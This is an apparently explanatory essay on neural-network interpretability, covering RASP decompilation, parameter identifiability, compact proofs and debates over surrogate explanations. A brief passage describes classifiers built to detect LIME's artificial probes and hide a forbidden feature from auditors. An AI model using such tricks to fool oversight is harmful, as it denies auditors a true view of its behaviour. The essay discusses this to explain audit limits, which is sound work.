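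Translating the network into a more readable language does not guarantee any of these. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, rewrote small transformers in a version of RASP, the language modelled on a transformer's operations. The translation is exact if the transformer meets one condition on how it rescales its internal values, and a person can follow any single line. But one four-layer transformer that found the most frequent character in a string became a program of 16,201,616 lines, while a transformer of that size has only about 3 million weights.

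The program is so long because it keeps a separate variable for every route information can take through the network. It starts with two variables, one for the tokens and one for their positions. Each layer of this transformer multiplies the number of variables by ten, so the fourth layer starts with 2,000. Each of its four attention heads can compare any variable with any other, and each comparison needs its own line. That makes 4 × 2,000², or 16 million lines, for the last layer alone.

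Putnam's distinction still holds in this case, but in a different form. He contrasted a description that is easy to understand with a simulation that might leave out the mechanism. The exact program leaves nothing out but is still hard to understand, like the list of particles in his peg example.

### When behaviour determines the weights

Networks A and B, which both compute |x|, show that outputs alone do not always reveal the mechanism. But for many ReLU networks, if the architecture (the number of layers and units, and how they connect) is known, complete behaviour determines the weights apart from two harmless kinds of change. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) describes these as reordering the units within a layer, and multiplying a unit's outgoing weights by a positive number while dividing its incoming weights by the same number. For example,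 ReLU(x) always equals ½ReLU(2x).

Network A is itself determined in this way. Suppose we know that a network has one input, a single layer of two ReLU units and no direct connection from input to output. If it computes |x|, it must be A, up to reordering and rescaling of the units. The output has slope −1 left of zero and 1 right of zero, and a ReLU unit has zero slope where it is off, so the network needs one unit that is on only for negative inputs and one that is on only for positive inputs. B is an alternative to A only because it has a direct connection, so someone who knew the architecture could tell them apart without looking inside either network.

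In larger networks, the evidence comes from creases in the output, which *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) calls folds. Each unit switches on along some boundary in the input space, and the output can crease there. A first-layer unit's crease is straight, but a deeper unit's crease can bend where it crosses the crease of a unit in an earlier layer.

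A small network with inputs x and y shows how much this reveals. Its first layer has the units ReLU(x) and ReLU(y), its second layer has one unit, and the output is

ReLU(ReLU(y) − 2ReLU(x) − 1)

Three creases meet at the point x = 0, y = 1. One runs left along y = 1, one rises to the right along y = 1 + 2x, and one goes straight up along x = 0. The output is zero below the first two, which form a single crease that belongs to the second-layer unit and bends at x = 0. The vertical crease belongs to the first-layer unit ReLU(x). An observer who sees only the outputs can work this out, because the vertical crease is the only one of the three that doesn't border the region where the output is zero. The slope of the bent crease's rising part then gives the size of the weight, 2.

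The same network also shows how outputs can fail to reveal weights. ReLU(y) switches on at y = 0, but the second-layer unit is off there, so the output has no crease. Replacing ReLU(y) with ReLU(y + 0.5) and the final −1 with −1.5 would leave every output unchanged. An intervention would still distinguish the two networks. If x is negative and we fix the altered unit's value at 2, the original network outputs 1 and the new one outputs 0.5.

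### Which networks the theorems cover

Phuong and Lampert's theorem covers single-output networks whose layers, from the input to the last hidden layer, never get wider and have at least two units each. For each such architecture, they construct a network with the property that any "general" network of the same architecture that computes the same function is a copy with its units reordered and rescaled. General networks are those without exact coincidences, such as two units that cancel each other out, and almost all networks are general. But they build this network specially so that bends link its layers, and the theorem doesn't imply that most networks of that architecture are unique in this way.

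Rolnick and Kording (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that the arrangement of a network's linear regions determines its architecture, weights and biases. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, explain that this result compares only networks that meet certain geometric conditions. For example, the creases of any two units in neighbouring layers must cross, and every crease must be visible in the output.

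Even then, the direction of the units in the last hidden layer can be ambiguous. ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) have their crease in the same place, and the difference between them is just z. If these differences cancel, several units can face the other way without any effect on the output, as in these two networks:

- Network C: ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) + ReLU(−x − y)
- Network D: ReLU(−x) + ReLU(−y) + ReLU(x + y)

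When x and y are both 1, C computes 1 + 1 + 0 and D computes 0 + 0 + 2. They also agree on every other input. Switching off the first unit for this input lowers C's output to 1 but leaves D's at 2. C and D have the same architecture, so they are a better example than A and B of networks whose mechanism can't be inferred from their behaviour. But such pairs are rare, because a small random change to C's weights would almost certainly spoil the cancellation, and then no network like D would match C.

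Grillo and Montúfar prove that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer includes a network whose function determines its weights among all networks of that architecture. The same is true of any network with sufficiently similar weights. The "most" in their title refers to architectures, and the theorem doesn't give the share of weight settings for which this holds. It does give the number of independent directions in which the function can vary. For a digit-recognition network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and ten outputs, that number is 79,410. The network has 79,510 weights and constants, but rescaling removes one direction for each of the 100 hidden units.

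Other networks with the same architecture can be much less determined by their behaviour. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) had already found that the amount of redundancy varies from one setting of the weights to another. Redundancy can remain even when a network needs all its units, as Grillo and Montúfar show by constructing examples. In these networks, two units in the last hidden layer are always on, so their values u and v never reach a crease. We can change the first unit to compute u + 0.1v and adjust the outgoing weights to subtract 0.1v again. The 0.1 could be any small number, so infinitely many networks have the same behaviour. This freedom survives small changes to the weights, unlike the coincidence in C and D.

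More possibilities appear when the architecture is unknown. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give this pair of networks:

- ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x))
- ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Two ReLU networks can both output 0 when x is negative, x when it is between 0 and 1, and 1 when it is larger, even though one has two hidden layers and the other has one. Zhang and Bölcskei describe every case of this kind by translating networks into formulas of a logic in which statements can have any degree of truth from 0 to 1. Apart from some degenerate networks, two networks agree on all inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the axioms of this logic can turn one formula into the other in a finite number of steps. This identifies all the networks that share a behaviour but gives no reason to prefer one of them. The problem depends on the use of ReLU.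 Phuong and Lampert cite a 1994 result that, for networks using the smooth function tanh instead, behaviour determines both the architecture and the weights, up to reordering and changes of sign.

These theorems weaken the contrast between simulation and mechanism, because a surrogate can contain a network's mechanism without describing any of its units. A rule set with one linear formula per region can match a ReLU network exactly. If the network's behaviour determines its weights, and we know its architecture, the rules contain enough information to work out every weight, and therefore what would happen if any unit were switched off.

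This guarantee doesn't extend to approximate rules like Putnam's. The theorems require exact agreement at every point in a continuous range of inputs, which no amount of testing can establish. Phuong and Lampert treat it as a separate question whether networks with similar outputs must have similar weights. The theorems also apply to plain ReLU networks, but language models contain attention and other operations.

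The contrast between mechanism and perspicuity still holds. Someone who worked out all 79,510 of a network's parameters from its behaviour would understand it no better than its owner already did.

### From 16 million lines to three

Huang and colleagues did not stop at the exact translation. They cut the 16-million-line program down to three lines, which do the following:

1. Work out what share of the string each character makes up.
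2. Use the shares as scores.
3. Turn the scores into probabilities, so that the most frequent character gets the highest.

In "abaca", a makes up 60 percent of the letters and b and c make up 20 percent each, so the answer is a. The exact translation of a single-layer transformer had 56 lines and was reduced to an equivalent three-line program.

A transformer normally rescales its internal values by an amount that depends on how spread out they are, which makes an exact translation impossible. Huang and colleagues first replace this with a fixed rescaling and check whether the transformer still gives the same answers. They then attach a gate to each connection and train the gates to shut as many connections as possible while keeping the outputs close to the originals. Because the full program is too long to write out, they start by removing lines in large groups. Finally, they try to replace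 the remaining tables of numbers with standard operations, such as a test of whether two tokens are the same.

They call the result a success if the program and the transformer give the same answer for at least 90 percent of inputs. If the answer is a sequence, every token must match.

All the transformers learned from strings of up to 50 tokens, and Huang and colleagues tested them on strings of up to 150. Some kept working on the longer strings, which researchers call length generalisation. Earlier work had suggested that this happens when a task has a short RASP program. If so, those transformers should be the ones that reduce to short programs. For the best model on each task, the results largely agreed:

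| Type of task | Worked on longer strings | Of these, reduced to a short program | Failed on longer strings | Of these, reduced to a short program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, such as sorting | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The same pattern appeared in models trained on the same task, which was to copy a string with no repeated tokens. A model with two layers and one attention head per layer was 99 percent accurate on the longest strings, and the method recovered its program. A model with four layers and four heads per layer was perfect on strings of up to 50 tokens but got none of the longest ones right, and the method failed to recover its program.

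The recovered copying program is easy to follow. At each position, it first records the preceding token. To choose the next token to write, it finds the position whose preceding token is the one it has just written, and copies the token there. For example, if it is copying "k d m" and has just written k, it finds the position after k and copies d. Researchers had already proposed this mechanism for copying, and the method found it automatically.

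The link between reducing to a short program and working on longer strings is imperfect. Huang and colleagues also trained ten models with different random seeds for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, two of the ten models reduced to short programs, though none worked on longer strings. On a harder copying task, all ten worked on longer strings, but only seven reduced to short programs.

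These programs are much better evidence about mechanism than a decision tree fitted to a network's outputs, because every part of them comes from a part of the transformer, and interventions determined which parts to keep. But a program can disagree with the transformer on up to a tenth of inputs. Pruning also shows only that the remaining parts are enough to give the answer, so the removed parts may still affect the answer when they are present. Méloux and colleagues found dozens of sufficient circuits in a network with only six hidden neurons. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for ordinary transformers. They test their own method on artificial transformers, made by compiling a RASP program into weights and then training a more natural network to preserve its computation.

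One of Huang and colleagues' results suggests that this problem may affect programs less than it affects circuits. Their ten models for finding the most frequent character had seven different circuits after pruning, but all ten gave the same program. The circuits may have differed only in details that don't affect the algorithm.

Putnam said only that a simulation need not be perspicuous, so a surrogate that both predicts and explains is consistent with his claim. But it is evidence against treating simulation and understanding as separate achievements. Huang and colleagues used a mechanical procedure to turn an exact simulation that nobody could read into a readable one. So far this works only for small transformers trained on one task. They think a whole language model is unlikely to have a short program because its training text is so varied, though it might contain short programs for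 particular tasks.

### Proofs that need the mechanism

The rule for |x| is short and doesn't describe a mechanism. Nobody can test a network on infinitely many numbers, so showing that it always follows the rule requires a proof. For network A, the proof is that when x is at least 0, the first unit gives x and the second gives 0, and when x is negative, the first gives 0 and the second gives −x. For network B, the proof is that the output is 2x − x when x is at least 0 and 0 − x otherwise. Each proof goes through the steps of its own network, so anyone who has followed the proof also knows how that network works.

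Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined this connection in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained transformers with one layer and one attention head to output the largest of several numbers, and looked for proofs that a model's accuracy was at least some percentage. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the model on every one of them is a valid proof that gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how the model works.

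A shorter proof has to exploit how the model works. The attention head attends mostly to the largest number, and the model then copies that number to the output. A proof can therefore check how much more attention each number gets than each smaller one, and assume the worst about the rest of the input, instead of running the model on every input. The numbers range from 0 to 63, so there are only 2,016 pairs to check. The actual proofs are more complicated because they also have to account for the numbers' positions and imperfect copying, but they save work in the same way.

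Gross and colleagues devised 102 proof strategies and tested them on models trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy than exhaustive testing did. They also seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism. Strategies based on a more faithful account of it gave better guarantees.

The main obstacle was noise in the weights. A trained network follows its algorithm only approximately, and checking each small deviation would make the proof too long. A short proof therefore has to allow for the worst case, in which all the deviations are in the harmful direction. Suppose 32 deviations each add or subtract 0.1. If their signs are random, they typically add up to about 0.6, but the proof has to allow for 3.2. These allowances grow with each step of the computation, and the guarantee can become worthless even though the model is nearly always right.

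Later studies have extended the idea to other small networks. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, studied networks that learn to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so the networks have 14,400 possible inputs. Their explanation led to a proof that took about a third as long as exhaustive testing and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. Explanations from earlier studies of the same task had seemed convincing but gave no useful guarantee. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, studied transformers that add numbers and keep only the remainder after division. They found that the hidden units together approximate the area under a curve, as a row of narrow rectangles would, and used this to replace a calculation over every unit and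 input with a bound that is much faster to compute.

A two-thirds reduction is modest, but a language model has too many possible inputs to test them all, so any guarantee that covers every input has to exploit some structure.

Nobody has proved that every short proof requires an understanding of the mechanism. The number L, which limits how fast a network's output can change, can be calculated in one pass through the weights without learning anything about the algorithm, although it is usually far too large to guarantee much about accuracy. The evidence linking short proofs to understanding is a tendency among small networks whose algorithms people had already worked out. If the tendency is general, Putnam's distinction has a limit. People can predict a network without understanding it if they only need tests on a sample of inputs, but they may need the mechanism to be sure that the predictions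 will always be right.

### Many small heuristics

Short programs and short proofs are possible only if the network has a simple mechanism. Some evidence suggests that language models often lack one, even for tasks with a well-known algorithm.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how several language models, including Llama 3, answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used interventions to find the parts of each model that mattered and then examined individual neurons. Each important neuron followed a crude heuristic. One raised the scores of answers between 150 and 180 when the result fell in that range. Others responded to the size of one of the numbers or to a remainder.

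The neurons' effects add up to produce the answer, which no single neuron computes. For 226 − 68, suppose one neuron favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers from 140 to 160, and a third favours answers that end in 8. The only answer all three favour is 158, which is correct. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons whose heuristics applied to a prompt, accuracy fell more than when they switched off the same number of other important neurons. They concluded that the models rely on what they call a "bag of heuristics" rather than on memorised answers or a general algorithm.

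*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a simpler mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates the sum at about 92. Another group computes the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together these give 95. The method is short enough to describe in two sentences, though it differs from the one children learn at school.

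Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that language models do use an algorithm to add. They found that three models of 6 to 8 billion weights represent numbers along a helix, a spiral whose coordinates repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. The models appear to add two numbers by combining their rotations, much as moving a clock hand forward five hours from nine o'clock brings it to two. They could not establish exactly how the neurons do this.

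This study and Nikankin and colleagues' study examine some of the same models, so the two accounts may describe the same computation at different levels. A ReLU-like neuron that receives a pattern repeating every ten steps would be expected to favour answers ending in a particular digit, such as 8. A collection of heuristics at the level of neurons could therefore be a compact algorithm at the level of the whole layer. If so, whether a network is a bag of heuristics depends partly on which parts the investigator chooses to describe.

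The models that Huang and colleagues could not reduce to a program are harder to interpret. They think transformers that fail on longer strings may rely on heuristics that have no short program. To check this, they took six models that were almost perfect on strings of up to 50 tokens but poor on longer ones, and looked for programs that matched the models on the shorter strings only. With this looser requirement, they could reduce three of the models but not the other three. We would expect those three failures if the models used a patchwork of heuristics that happens to cover the training range.

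A failed search does not prove that a transformer lacks a simple mechanism. One of the transformers that the method could not reduce had learned to recognise strings without three 0s in a row, and it was perfectly accurate at every length tested. A very short program for that behaviour exists, but the method failed because the transformer's predictions changed too much when its rescaling was held constant. Perhaps the transformer uses a complicated mechanism for a simple task, or a simple one that this version of RASP cannot express. The results for addition are also inconclusive, because Huang and colleagues' best model for that task was only 50 percent accurate even on strings of the length it was trained on.

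Putnam's distinction is strongest for a network that really consists of heuristics. Such a network resembles the work of his tinker. People can simulate it exactly, list its parts and check each one by intervention, yet there may be no short description that covers them all. The list might still be useful, since Nikankin and colleagues could sort most of the neurons they examined into a few types, such as those that respond to a range or to a remainder. A reader who knows the types understands roughly how the model gets 158, but would have to go back to the individual neurons to predict which sums it will get wrong.

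## Can a surrogate explain a network it does not resemble inside?

A decision tree fitted to a network's answers contains none of the network's units, yet people often call it an explanation of the network. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether it is one. They disagree about some facts, such as how often surrogates are wrong, and they also want answers to different questions about the network.

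### "Explanations must be wrong"

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case against surrogates. Rudin argues that an explanation completely faithful to a network would equal the network, so nobody would need the original. Any surrogate simpler than the network must therefore be wrong about some inputs. One that agrees with the network 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time, so people cannot trust it.

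This argument depends on treating a network's outputs and its steps as the same thing. The rule for |x| gives the same output as networks A and B for every number, but it isn't equal to either of them. Rudin is right that nobody would need A or B just to get the outputs, but the rule still predicts those outputs correctly. The 10 percent is also less worrying if people can run the network, because they can compare its answer with the surrogate's in each case and discard the surrogate's explanation when the two differ.

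Rudin's other objection is stronger because it applies even when the surrogate gives the same answers as the original model. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores. Their model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and they accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, and that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. A linear model might therefore give weight to race only because it cannot reproduce a nonlinear relationship.

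Suppose a network flags everyone with at least three earlier arrests and uses no other information. If 80 percent of people in the north of a city and 20 percent in the south have that many arrests, the rule "flag people from the north" agrees with the network 80 percent of the time. Changing only the address on a form from north to south changes the rule's answer but not the network's, so the rule is wrong about the network's behaviour on altered inputs as well as its mechanism. This test doesn't require looking inside the network, but outsiders usually can't run it on a proprietary tool.

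Rudin recommends using models that people can understand from the start. Three rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as the COMPAS risk score, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistyped 1 percent of these, nearly three quarters of the forms would contain at least one error. Rudin's advice is good for data with a few meaningful columns, but nobody can write a model with so few rules for a task like conversation.

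### Useful falsehoods

Scientists often explain things with models they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats gas particles as if they never interacted, yet it helps explain why a balloon swells as it rises. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) reports that the philosopher Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that methods such as LIME can explain networks in the same way. These methods simplify the network, indicate which inputs made a difference, and focus on one causal pattern among many.

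Sullivan takes the comparison seriously but points out that idealisations can fail. In 2021 the Dutch health institute built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. As a result, it attributed too much of the pollution to farms, and the assumption was later abandoned. By contrast, the false assumption in the gas law is harmless at low pressure and high temperature, where physicists can correct for interactions between molecules and see that the corrections hardly matter.

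On the theory of idealisation that Sullivan applies, a model may distort only what makes no difference to the result. Sullivan suggests two ways to check this for a surrogate:

- The output test: the surrogate gives the same output as the network for every input.
- The removal test: the network's decision stays the same after the removal of any combination of the inputs that the surrogate treats as irrelevant.

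Testing combinations of inputs matters because either of two inputs may be enough to produce the same decision. Suppose a bank's network approves anyone with a high income or large savings, and an applicant has both. The decision reverses only if an investigator removes both inputs, so an explanation that treated both as irrelevant would pass if the investigator removed only one at a time. With ten supposedly irrelevant inputs, there are 1,023 combinations to test.

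Sullivan concludes that LIME fails the output test, as does SHAP, a similar method that divides the credit for an output among the inputs. In one comparison, even the best method only approached 85 percent agreement with the network. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had run the removal test, but doubts that either method would reliably pass, because researchers have built classifiers for which both methods fail to identify the most important input.

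A surrogate could pass both tests and still reveal nothing about a network's internal steps, as the |x| rule does for A and B. Fleisher's defence therefore works best for explaining which inputs made a difference, which is often what a rejected loan applicant wants to know. The defence doesn't help someone who wants to know which units made a difference, because the surrogate doesn't include them.

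Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, avoid this difficulty by making no claim about the network's hidden reasoning. They follow the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who held that a good scientific theory must agree with everything observable but need not be true about anything unobservable. Their surrogate must match every recorded output of the network, and whoever maintains it must revise it whenever a new output contradicts it.

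That position is sensible when a network's owner keeps the weights secret. But van Fraassen was cautious about things that nobody can observe, whereas anyone with a network's weights can read the value of every hidden unit. Müller and colleagues also allow investigators to record internal measurements. Investigators who have the weights and still leave out the internal values do so by choice.

### Parts that correspond

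Philosophers who study mechanisms require an explanatory model to do more than match outputs. Zhao and colleagues quote a requirement that David Kaplan and Carl Craver proposed for neuroscience. The model's variables must correspond to the parts, activities or organisation of the real mechanism, and the links between variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts. The |x| rule does not meet this requirement because it has no variables for anything between input and output.

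Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a similar standard for neural networks. A mechanistic explanation, as they define it, has four properties:

- It is about the network itself, not a larger system that contains it.
- It refers to real parts of the network.
- It traces an unbroken chain of causes from input to output.
- Evidence could show it to be false.

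A surrogate that only matches a network's outputs has what some researchers call behavioural faithfulness. They also want explanatory faithfulness, which requires the steps of the explanation to match the network's own steps.

This definition excludes decision trees fitted to outputs, but it doesn't show that such trees explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they only want to mark the boundary of a field and that other approaches may be useful. Their formal definition of explanatory faithfulness is also too weak. It requires only that the values at each layer closely match, so the cross-layer transcoder that skipped a step would pass. Later, they require the causal structure to match at every stage, and the transcoder would fail that test.

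Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks are already explainable, whatever their size. They apply four standard accounts of explanation. In one, an explanation deduces an event from laws and facts. In another, it identifies the parts and activities that produce the event. Anyone with the weights can provide both. Given an input of 3, network A's units output 3 and 0, and the sum is 3. The same kind of deduction for a network with a billion weights would be extremely long but just as valid. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that a complex explanation is harder to understand but is still an explanation.

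They treat interpretation as the separate activity of turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. The new explanation may be approximate or cover only part of the original. On this view, Putnam's list of particles explains why the peg fits through the square hole but lacks an interpretation.

Separating the two ideas removes some confusion but leaves open how much of the original explanation an interpretation has to keep. The |x| rule is easier to understand than B's calculation, but it is hardly an interpretation of that calculation, since the rule would be the same for A.

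### Explaining a model and explaining the world

Scientists often train a network on data about a system such as the brain or the climate, and then study the network in the hope of learning about that system. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that a faithful explanation of a reliable model is not enough to learn about the system. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens in the world, and an explanation is faithful if it matches the model. Reliability and faithfulness together don't show that the model works in the same way as the system it predicts.

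Zhao and colleagues note that a barometer can predict the weather but does not produce it. Suppose a network predicts storms perfectly from the position of a barometer's needle, and an explanation correctly reports that the network relies on the needle. The network is reliable and the explanation is faithful, but nobody can cause a storm by pushing the needle. A more detailed description of the network wouldn't show what causes storms. Oh and Jin apply their argument to circuits as well, because even a perfect account of a circuit describes only the network.

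Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, similarly distinguishes interpretations directed at the model from those directed at the world. A network's inputs and outputs stand for real quantities, such as a person's height, but Duede finds no general reason to think its hidden units do. He compares networks to a model of fluids in which time moves in jumps and space is a flat grid. This model can reproduce large-scale patterns of flow, but anyone who took the grid literally would draw false conclusions about real fluids.

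Oh and Jin accept that explanations of networks can suggest hypotheses about the world. But support for those hypotheses has to come from elsewhere, such as established theory or an experiment on the phenomenon itself. For example, most of the surprising relationships in Liu and Yang's stroke models did not hold among later patients.

### Choosing the questions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) suggests a way to compare these standards. It treats every explanation as a surrogate built to answer a chosen set of questions about a network. The questions may be about ordinary inputs, altered inputs, or the effect of setting a hidden unit to a particular value. The investigator must also choose which forms of explanation to allow and how to measure errors.

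The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard statistical analysis found apparent responses to the people's emotions. A network with random weights can serve as the salmon for AI research. In one demonstration, a simple probe used the internal values of a randomised language model to predict whether film reviews were positive, and it did better than guessing. Probes, like alignment maps, therefore need to be tested on networks with random weights too, for comparison.

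If an explanation is an answer to chosen questions, then what people want to use a surrogate for determines how closely its internals must resemble the network's.

### Forecasting ordinary outputs

Müller and colleagues use the example of a network that predicts whether an abalone, a kind of sea snail, is old enough to harvest. A farm worker who only wants to know how the network will classify the next batch needs a surrogate that agrees with the network on abalones like those in earlier batches, even if the two work differently inside.

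A surrogate can match every recorded output and still be useless for a new snail, as a list of those outputs would be. Müller and colleagues offer no guarantee about unobserved outputs. The worker therefore also needs to test the surrogate on snails that weren't used to build it, and to test it again if the farm starts raising a different variety.

A worker who wants to know the snails' real ages can't judge a surrogate only by how well it matches the network. In one of Eshbaugh's experiments, a linear surrogate accounted for 92 percent of the variation in a network's predictions of medical insurance costs, but it matched the actual costs less closely.

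### Finding a shortcut

Networks sometimes rely on a shortcut, a pattern that works in the training data but has little to do with the task, like the snow behind the wolves in Ribeiro and colleagues' photographs. A surrogate can expose a shortcut only if it correctly identifies which inputs affect the output. LIME correctly identified the snow, but ProPublica's linear model may have been wrong about the effect of race.

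An investigator who can query the network can test explanations from the surrogate instead of trusting them. For example, they can paste a husky onto a snowy background and see whether the network's answer changes to "wolf". The surrogate then only has to provide good candidates to test, and its false alarms only waste time. This approach worked in the stroke study, where GPT-6 Astra found nearly all the planted flaws despite raising many false alarms.

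The task is harder if the network's owner wants to hide the shortcut. LIME's altered inputs often don't resemble real ones, so a dishonest owner can build a classifier that uses a forbidden feature for real applicants and a harmless one for anything that looks artificial. Researchers used this method to build some of the deceptive classifiers that Sullivan mentions. An auditor would need realistic test cases or access to the network's internals.

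### Using the surrogate instead of the network

A surrogate can also replace the network. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, trained networks to play simple games and control simulated machines. They then used a method called VIPER to turn each network into a decision tree, so that they could prove that the tree was safe. VIPER works as follows:

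1. Let the network play, and record its move in each situation.
2. Train a tree to imitate these moves, giving more weight to situations in which a bad move would be costly.
3. Let the tree play, and record what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches.
4. Add these examples to the rest and train a new tree.
5. Repeat the last two steps many times and keep the best tree.

The weighting is necessary because a surrogate's fidelity can be a poor predictor of its success. Bastani and colleagues describe a corridor with a large prize just below a spot near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. An ideal player starts in the middle, walks left to that spot and steps down. A surrogate that always walks left agrees with the ideal player everywhere except at that spot, but it wins nothing. A surrogate that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere and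 wins nearly as much as the ideal player.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| A simplified version of the game Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three scores are the highest possible. An older method without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly, about ten times as many as VIPER.

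In the simplified Pong, a ball bounces around a box and a paddle has to stop it from hitting the floor. The tree played perfectly in tests, but Bastani and colleagues then used a program called Z3 to search for starting positions from which it would lose, and Z3 found one. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. They fixed this in two ways, by adding a rule for that situation or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either change, Z3 proved in less than five seconds that the tree never loses, as long as the ball obeys the game's simple physics and starts within a stated range of positions and speeds.

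Proofs about networks were much slower than proofs about the tree. For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues measured how much a situation could change before the tree chose a different move. Each measurement took less than three seconds. A leading tool for networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of five situations and did not finish the fifth within an hour.

The original network did not lose from the starting position that defeated the tree, so the surrogate had introduced a flaw. Bastani and colleagues also had no way of knowing whether the network lost from some other position. The proof is about the tree alone and would be just as valid if the tree had nothing in common with the network. It also doesn't require anyone to understand the tree, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the deeper VIPER trees are too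 large for a person to work through.

This approach follows Rudin's advice to use the simpler model, and uses the network only to train it. It works only for tasks that a tree of manageable size can perform. Nguyen's n-gram rules, for example, are far too inaccurate to replace a language model.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Engineers who find that a network relies on snow may want to remove the units responsible and predict what else will change. For that, the surrogate needs parts that correspond to the network's parts, and changing one of them must have the same effect as changing its counterpart in the network.

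A surrogate that leaves out one part of a network can wrongly predict the effect of removing another. Suppose two hidden units both switch on when a photograph contains snow, and the network answers "wolf" if at least one of them is on. A surrogate with only one snow unit gives the same answer as the network for every photograph, and its unit corresponds to a real one. It predicts that removing this unit will stop the network from answering "wolf", but the network still answers "wolf" because its other snow unit switches on. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that researchers have found this kind of compensation in real networks and call it the hydra effect.

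Current surrogates can sometimes predict how an edit will change a network, as the transcoder features linked to hesitation did, but Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model became less reliable over successive layers. Engineers can check each prediction by editing a copy of the network.

### Ruling out rare harmful behaviour

Suppose an AI assistant gives dangerous instructions in response to one prompt in ten million. A surrogate that never does this, but otherwise gives the same answers, has a fidelity of 99.99999 percent. Comparing the two on 100,000 random prompts would have a 99 percent chance of finding no difference. Yet if the assistant answered a billion prompts a day, it would give dangerous instructions about 100 times a day, and anyone who discovered a prompt that triggered them could use it again.

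Rudin's objection to imperfect surrogates is most convincing here, because the few cases the surrogate gets wrong may be the only ones that matter. A small real example is Weiss and colleagues' e-mail network, which passed every test but accepted "25.net" as an address.

An explanation of how the network normally works is not enough either, because the harmful answer may come from units that are inactive on every input anyone has studied. The explanation would also have to show that nothing else in the network can change the result. Gross and colleagues' proofs do this, but only for very small transformers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise observe that guaranteeing a network's behaviour requires a more precise explanation than steering it does.

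A surrogate can still help people look for harmful behaviour in a network, because any prompt where the two disagree is worth investigating. But a search that finds no harmful prompts does not rule them out.
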